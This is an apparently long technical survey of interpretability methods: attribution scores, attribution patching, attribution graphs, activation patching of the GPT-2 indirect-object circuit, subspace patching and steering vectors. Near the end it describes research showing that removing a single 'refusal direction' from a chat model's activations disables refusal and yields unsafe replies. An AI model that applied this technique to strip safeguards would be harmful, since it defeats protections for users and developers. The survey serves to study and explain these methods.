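Integrated gradients with one feature shows why a score can fail to predict the effect of an edit. The score is f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline, so it depends on the output at two points and not on the slope at either. Suppose a loan model's approval rate rises with income near an applicant's present income but is still lower there than at the baseline. Income would then get a negative score, although earning a little more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both. The proof requires a baseline outside the range of interest and a class of models flexible enough for the slope to change between the two, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which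 the scores are correct.

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the scores mislead in practice. For a simple family of curves, ax^n − x with a drawn from a bell curve, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at detecting whether the change had an effect and at predicting the effect's direction. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data but not on the images. However, the image test changed only single pixels, and most people use saliency maps to answer broader questions.

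Their way round the theorem is to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. Take a model whose output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and suppose the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. A test that tries n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects the effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. The method is reliable because it carries out the edits instead of predicting them. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient alone is enough for a sufficiently small change.

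### The dispute over attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against treating attention weights as attribution scores. The weights resemble scores computed by the network itself because they are positive, add up to 1, and set how much each position contributes to the mixture an attention head passes on. But in the paper's experiments, mainly on recurrent networks (which read a text word by word) with a single attention layer, the weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

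Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed, so a single trained network might not be able to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to match the original's predictions with different attention. They also gave the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. That network did better with these weights than with uniform ones, so the weights held information about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, a network with uniform attention was about as accurate as the original, so those datasets were a poor test of whether attention explains a network's predictions.

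Even after this reply, Jain and Wallace are right to warn that a high weight on a word is not enough to conclude that removing the word would change the output. Their stronger argument, from the existence of alternative weights, fails because other weights may lead to the same answer even if the network relied on the ones it had, just as several circuits can compute XOR. Attention weights exactly describe one step of the computation, in which a head copies a share of each position's vector. In the bracket networks, almost all the weight went to one position, and blocking that link had the expected effect. In deeper layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words, so the weight on that position doesn't measure how much the head takes from the word itself.

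### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect of an internal edit directly, but it needs a separate run for every component and every prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster estimate. Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, a + δ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and M the output score of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Then

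- the true effect of the patch is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), and
- the estimate is ∇M(a) · δ, the gradient multiplied by the size of the change.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats M as a straight line, so it can miss effects or exaggerate them. If M(a) = min(a, 1), changing a from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of 0 but a true effect of −1. Changing a from 0 to 2 has an estimated effect of 2 but a true effect of 1.

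Both errors occur in real networks. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimates with real patches in a small network that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice their size. Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails completely when M is the KL divergence between the edited and the original output, which researchers often use. This divergence is 0 without an edit and can never be negative, so the unedited network is at a minimum and every gradient is 0, however large the true effects of the edits are.

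Yet on two of three tasks, the estimates were better than a method based on real patches at recovering circuits that people had previously identified. Syed and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring connections, which requires ranking the connections well but not estimating the size of each effect accurately. They also caution that the circuits people found are an imperfect standard.

How well the estimates agree with real edits varies from almost perfectly to not at all:

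- **By component.** *RelP* (2025) measured the correlation on a task with two names in three sizes of GPT-2. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.979, depending on the model's size and the kind of activation. With an alternative rule for passing scores backwards through the network, every correlation was at least 0.85.
- **By model.** *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.946 in one model that controls robots and 0.089 in another.
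- **By edit.** *FlyHack* (2026) studied simulations of a fly's visual system, using the real effect of editing each connection. When the edit replaced a connection's signal with its average, estimates designed for that edit had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the real effects. Estimates designed for setting the signal to zero managed 0.126.

The fly result is another example of the baseline problem, since an estimate for one replacement value is weak evidence about the effect of another. The most important connections still ranked high, even in the mismatched estimates.

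### Where the errors come from

*AtP* (2024) traced missed effects to two causes. One is saturated attention, where the gradient is close to 0 although a large change would matter. The other is cancellation, where a component's positive effect by one route and negative effect by another nearly cancel in the gradient, so a small error in either can hide a component that matters. Researchers had also suspected that LayerNorm, which rescales activations between layers, made the estimates less accurate. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 Small and found no improvement in the estimates.

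Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

Δ − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, so the first part measures how much the gradient changes along the edit. Most of that change came from the rest of the network, not from the patched neuron's own curvature. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone left errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. Calculating δᵀHδ through the whole network takes one more backward pass, and splitting the edit into several small steps makes the correction more accurate.

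The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task replaces one name in a sentence with another, and the factual task replaces a word with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction, one step | With correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
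| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

Across the 14 model-task pairs, the uncorrected error ranged from 7% to 69%. For Pythia, the edit was so large that a single correction overshot. On the factual tasks, neither version removed much of the error, so knowing the curvature at a few points was not enough to predict the effects of those edits.

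Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the correction to the estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. In GPT-2, this ratio correctly flagged an attention head that had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task but was ranked 27th by attribution patching. As a general detector in Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of its warnings were false alarms.

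Another remedy is to make a few real edits and use the results to correct the predictions. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that predictions for the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on some prompts reduced the error in predicted average effects on other factual prompts by 75% to 79%. Reusing corrections instead of making new edits depends on the new prompts being of the same kind as the measured ones.

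### Attribution graphs and the model they describe

Attribution patching scores components but doesn't show the steps between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, draw those steps as an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features imitate the output of the network's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately.
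2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and add a fixed correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate on this prompt. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling of activations at their original values.
3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of every later feature and to the output. These amounts are the edges of the graph.
4. They remove the features and edges with the least influence.

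Freezing makes every direct link between two features linear, so the gradient gives the exact effect of an edit of any size on the next feature's input. But this is true of the replacement model, not the original. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The corrections force the outputs to match on the chosen prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species. Matching outputs don't show that the mechanisms match, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that an edit to the replacement should have the same effect as the corresponding edit to the original.

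Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test by editing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to.

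For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which, but the comparison ignored signs, so it didn't test whether an ablation would strengthen or weaken a later feature. They also made the same edits in the replacement model and the original model and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer after the edit, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each layer after that, especially in the size of the effects.

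Several choices in the method make it easier for the edits to confirm the graph. The test edits keep the attention weights frozen in the original model too, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph. Only the indirect effects further along really test it. In the case studies, the researchers usually edited whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also pushed features to negative values instead of turning them off. In an example about acronyms, reversing one group's activation had little effect, and the effect became visible only at five times that strength.

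Later papers have repeated the comparison in other settings. *DifFRACT* (2026) built graphs for an image generator and ran its ablations in the original model, because ablations in the replacement model would agree with the graph by construction. It reports accuracy comparable to earlier results for language models. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. The strongest edges agreed substantially with the effects of real edits, but the agreement fell as conversations got longer, as one would expect if the effects left out of a first-order estimate add up.

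Freezing attention also leaves a gap in the graph that testing its existing edges can't reveal. When a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show why the model attended to that option. A researcher who wanted to change the model's choice would therefore find no edge for the step that selects the option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention weights through pairs of interacting features.

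## Circuit analysis: what patching and ablation establish

An attribution score estimates the effect of an edit without making it. In activation patching and ablation, researchers make the edit and measure the result, which establishes what that edit does on the tested prompts. Using the result to predict the effect of a different edit is less certain. For example, a component may be important even if removing it alone changed nothing. Much of the evidence on such inferences comes from one circuit in an early language model.

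### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object in sentences with two names. If a text says that Mary and John went to the store and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other. The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

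Patching needs a second prompt with the same form but no information about the answer. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated. In its basic form, patching has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the three-name ("corrupted") prompt and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
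3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite that component's activation with the stored one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the logit difference with the one from step 1. A drop means that the component carried information the model needed.

A restoring patch swaps the roles. It pastes a clean activation into the corrupted run, and the researcher checks whether the right answer returns.

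A head can affect the output directly or through later heads. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which delivers the replaced activation only to chosen receivers. They started at the output and worked backwards:

- **Name mover heads.** Corrupting the direct path from three heads in layers 9 and 10 to the output caused a large drop. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Two other heads work against them, and corrupting those raised the logit difference.
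- **S-inhibition heads.** Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect where the name movers attend. Corrupting this path shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John".
- **Duplicate token and induction heads.** These heads respond to the second "John" and supply the position of the first one to the S-inhibition heads.

The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. They find the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three names from the same template. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

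Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model discards the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is useful evidence because the search for the circuit had not involved such sentences, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of them without the circuit.

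### Sufficient and necessary components

The function f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), which was a problem for integrated gradients, also shows why corrupting and restoring can give different answers. Suppose x₁ = x₂ = 1 in the clean run and x₁ = x₂ = 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting one input in the clean run leaves f at 1, but restoring one input in the corrupted run raises f from 0 to 1. With the product x₁ · x₂, corrupting one input lowers the output from 1 to 0, but restoring one leaves it at 0.

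| Edit | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt x₁ in the clean run | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Corrupt both | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Restore x₁ in the corrupted run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Restore both | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

A researcher who only corrupts single inputs would see no effect in the capped sum, because each input is sufficient but not necessary. In the product, each input is necessary but not sufficient, so restoring only one at a time would have no effect.

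The same ambiguity affects tests of whole circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four tests, each with its own target:

| Test | Result expected of a correct circuit | Is {x₁} a correct circuit for the capped sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the circuit | Performance disappears | No |
| Restore the circuit | Performance returns | Yes |
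| Corrupt everything else | Performance stays | Yes |
| Restore everything else | Performance stays absent | No |

The last column applies their tests to the capped sum, with x₁ alone as the proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from corrupting everything outside their circuit. A circuit can do well on that test even if the model contains a second mechanism that does the same job.

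Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires that removing any subset K of the circuit leaves similar performance whether K is removed from the circuit or from the whole model. The circuit {x₁} fails because without x₁ it outputs 0, while the whole function still outputs 1. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a search that picked heads one by one to maximise the discrepancy reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore a good guide to the intact model's behaviour on these sentences, but it can be a poor guide to the effect of removing several of its heads.

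### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 Small contains something close to the capped sum. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model, found other heads that now supplied the answer, and called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended equally to both names or followed the subject.

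The suspected cause of this compensation in GPT-2 was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having spares. *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

That study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to measure a layer's direct and total effects on the answer's score. The direct effect is the change in score when the layer is replaced and all other layers keep their original outputs. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers. Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the score for "baseball", and later layers add back 1.4 when it is removed. The direct effect is then −2 and the total effect is −0.6. When a layer in the middle of the model was replaced, later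 layers restored about 70% of the loss.

The compensation had two sources. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted that token was gone. A small total effect may therefore mean that the component did little, that another component replaced it, or that an opposing component weakened in response.

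The effects of single ablations can also wrongly predict the effect of a joint ablation. In the capped sum, removing either input alone has an effect of 0, so adding the effects predicts 0 for removing both, but the true effect is −1. A developer who tried to remove a capability by ablating one component could leave most of it intact, and measuring the effect of ablating each component alone wouldn't show which combination to remove.

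### What replaces the removed activation

Removing a component means putting something in its place, and researchers choose differently. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with different choices:

- Cutting individual connections instead of replacing whole heads raised the score. With cuts only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is the version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.
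- Replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, also gave lower scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can match the model on average because scores that are too high on some sentences offset scores that are too low on others.

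Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that shows why no single replacement for a signal is correct. Its weights come from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Replacing that connection's signal with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt. Replacing it with zeros removes the position information, and the program fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

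For GPT-2, zero ablation tests everything needed to produce "Mary", including whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. The 87% therefore applies only to that choice. Joshi and colleagues interpret such a result as an effect of the chosen ablation, not as proof that the behaviour has a unique location. Even in tiny networks, many different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

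### The dispute over patching one direction

A head or layer can hold several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch single directions. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let h_A and h_B be a component's activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B along v gives

h_B + [(h_A · v) − (h_B · v)] v

This sets the coordinate along v to its value on A and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Even if the output then changes as expected, the model may not represent the feature along v.

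*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this conclusion can be wrong. Its smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

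If we patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the original state (1, 0, 1) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a successful patch should give, even though v has no h₃ component. The patch used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the model's answer. They searched both the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be an important part of the circuit. The MLP converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of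 its hidden activation have no effect on anything later. In the table, a 100% reduction means the model scores both names equally on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
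| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation, which replaces one state the layer actually produces with another, slightly improved the model's answers instead of making them worse. Patching one direction in that activation had a sizeable effect, but most of it disappeared when the patch left out a part of the direction that has no effect on its own. A dormant pathway would produce these results.

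Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, got nearly the same numbers but rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the patches reveal facts about how networks spread information across many neurons, and that the test in the table's third row rejects good explanations. In the small network, for example, the part of the h₃ direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

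The result is 1.8 because this vector has a length below 1. It gives the full 5 when rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, but so does the corresponding part of the suspect direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't pick out the correct direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small example are artificial, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the suspect direction replace h₃. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components.

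Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. However, their own experiments show that a low flip rate is weak evidence that a component carries no relevant information. Patching any single head in layer 8 along a trained direction flipped no answers, but patching the combined output of that layer's heads flipped about 48%. The logit difference can also halve without changing any answers, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

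The two groups mostly disagree about how to describe the patch, but the description affects what they predict. Changing the MLP direction can shift the model's answer whatever role the direction usually plays. Anyone who took the patch as evidence that the model relies on this MLP for name order would wrongly expect replacing the whole MLP activation to push the model toward an incorrect answer.

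### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing uses restoring patches to look for stored facts. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restores clean activations in one place at a time. If this brings back "Paris", that place supposedly holds the fact. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) introduced causal tracing along with a way to edit facts by changing the weights of an MLP layer, and it seems natural to edit the layer that tracing identifies.

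Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase's team also found that edits could succeed in weights where the fact was supposedly absent.

The algebra of the edit helps to explain this. A rank-one edit changes a weight matrix W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. On a prompt with hidden activation h, the layer's new output is

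(W + abᵀ)h = Wh + a(b · h)

If the editor chooses b so that b · h = 1, the output changes by exactly a, whatever W contained before. The edit can therefore write a new answer into a layer that never held the old one. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction in an MLP has an approximately equivalent rank-one edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway.

They showed this by training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just make the model return one particular answer and would probably not work for other facts. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the direction as evidence of how the model stores facts in general. It matters less for the point about editing, because a single-fact edit also has to produce only one new answer.

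Tracing finds places where restoring the right activation is enough to recover an answer, but it doesn't test whether editing weights there would make new information override the old. Even a successful edit may be narrow. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by Cohen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, which found that changing one fact often fails to change others that logically follow from it. For instance, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model might still say the tower is in France.

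### Edits outside the normal range

The small network with hidden values (x, 0, x) never produces the state (3, 2, 1) by itself. An edit that creates such a state is off-distribution, and we may learn little about ordinary runs from the network's response. In GPT-2, patching along the MLP direction made the layer's output differ strongly between the two name orders, in the opposite direction from normal.

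Miller and colleagues note that replacing activations with zeros or random noise can push a network far from its usual states, whereas using averages or activations from other prompts keeps it closer. Even these closer replacements can create new states. If an activation is −1 for one word order and 1 for the other, its average is 0, a value that never occurs naturally. An activation from another prompt did occur, but not alongside the current prompt's other activations.

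Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Zeroing the head removes this constant along with any information about the task, so ablating a head that has no role in choosing between the names could still cause a large drop in performance.

Pushing a model's activations outside their normal range can be appropriate in an experiment. Someone who plans to steer a deployed model will also do this, so the relevant test for them uses the same kind of push. The results are misleading when researchers use them to explain how the unedited model works.

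### How completely and selectively an edit changes a concept

Edits that target a concept can fail by leaving some of it behind or by damaging other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both failures in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. In "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the activation at the blank to change or remove the subject's number (singular or plural). They checked the result with separate validation probes, trained on different sentences in which one noun's number did not predict the other's.

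Completeness measures how close a validation probe's reading comes to the intended one. If an edit is meant to switch the subject to plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit is meant to remove the subject's number, the ideal reading is 0.5 for each value. With two values, the formula is

completeness = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

where p is the probe's probability for plural, so a reading of 0.9 gives only 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the probe's reading of the other noun's number changes, on a scale where 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

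The table gives each method's results in BERT's last layer, at the strength that maximised its reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value with linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value with a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same approach, with a combination of attacks | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
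| PGD | Same approach, in repeated steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace chosen to defeat linear classifiers | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both measures in every layer. The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective.

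An edit can spoil Harding's test of whether a network uses a property if it removes only part of the property, because the network may still be using what remains. It can also spoil the test by damaging other information, because the network may be reacting to the damage. The more reliable edits tended to change BERT's choice of verb more, as one would expect if BERT uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

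The low scores for removal may be partly due to how it was measured. Switching "boy" to plural has a natural counterpart in a sentence about "boys", but English has no nouns without number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on activations with number removed, and their readings of such activations may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility and regard it as a problem with removing a concept by any method. Comparing AlterRep with INLP supports their view, because both use the same classifiers, but AlterRep switches the value while INLP deletes it.

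### Guarantees over a declared set of edits

Patching results usually come from a sample of prompts and edits, and researchers often watch the scores accumulate and stop when the result looks clear. That habit makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* deals with this by requiring the researcher to declare the target in advance:

θ = average of Y(x, i), with prompts x drawn from D and edits i drawn from Π

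Here D is a distribution of prompts, Π is a distribution of edits, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For a restoring patch, Y is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch recovers, clipped to that range.

With a number of runs fixed in advance, a standard bound gives the sample size needed to estimate θ to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs. Researchers who check the results as they arrive can instead use a sequence of intervals that, with 95% confidence, all contain θ, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the result. In the paper's experiments, a version that adapts to the variance of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to reach its conclusions. Researchers can also concentrate on edits they suspect will fail, if they reweight the scores to match Π.

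On the indirect-object task, restoring the outputs of three name-mover heads recovered an estimated 96.4% of the clean behaviour, compared with 97.2% for a circuit of 13 heads. Certifying an average recovery of at least 90% took 110 runs for the three heads and 102 for the 13.

Changing Π can reverse the conclusion. Another experiment in the paper compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each edit swapped some of the retained neurons' activations between two images, and both networks received the same swap. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same answer in an estimated 99.0% of tests, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement between the same two networks fell to 68.9%, so a certificate obtained at 10% would have been a poor guide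 to their agreement at 50%.

Even within the declared distribution, the guarantee covers only the average, and an average recovery of 95% can include complete failure on one prompt in 20. Capping the score at 1 also hides the overshoots that Miller and colleagues found, because a patch that recovers 300% of the logit difference gets the same score as one that recovers 100%. The paper states that its method addresses estimation and can't settle whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

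The effect of editing the three name movers depends on the kind of edit. Restoring them is nearly enough to produce the right name, but Wang and colleagues found that removing them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. A certificate for restoring the heads therefore doesn't cover removing them. To cover removal, a researcher would have to include in Π the removal of single heads and of groups large enough to include the backups.

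## Whether the direction that detects a concept also steers it

Controlling a deployed model requires an edit that works on any prompt, without a second run to patch from. The usual choice is to steer with one fixed vector. Researchers normally find this vector by comparing activations recorded without any edit, so they are inferring the effect of an intervention from observations. They can test this inference by scoring the vector both as a detector and as an edit.

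### Representation engineering and its successes

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described the method of that name and applied it to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the method into two steps, reading and control. To read a concept, a researcher runs the model on contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and looks for a direction that separates their activations. To control the concept, the researcher steers the model with that direction. A direction that works for reading does not necessarily work for control.

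The best-known success concerns refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the mean difference r between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They used it for two edits:

- To suppress refusal, they removed the component along r at every layer and token position. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, each activation h became h − (r̂ · h) r̂.
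- To induce refusal, they added r to the activations on harmless requests.

The unedited chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction effectively disabled refusal and led to unsafe replies, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The choice of prompts probably helped. Because the models refused the harmful requests and normally accept harmless ones, the direction was also the average difference between refusing and complying.

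Different directions can have similar effects. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in activation space containing infinitely many directions that can each mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the request gives too little information. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering along them produced a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of sparse autoencoder latents common to all the categories, with other latents shaping the style of each refusal.

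Researchers have also steered models with directions for truth. Marks and Tegmark found a direction along which a linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones across many topics, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Li and colleagues, cited by Galeone and colleagues, used probes to find truth-related directions and added them during generation to make a model more honest. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that both studies also found that the mean difference could steer better than a trained probe's direction.

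A more recent success concerns confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four answers, then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain in the second round when its first-round confidence was 0.1 higher.

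They tested the causal claim in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could edit. They ranked questions by margin, which is the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The steering vector was the average activation on 25 questions with a large margin minus the average on 25 with a small one. They scaled this vector to at most 6% of the typical activation's length and added or subtracted it on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

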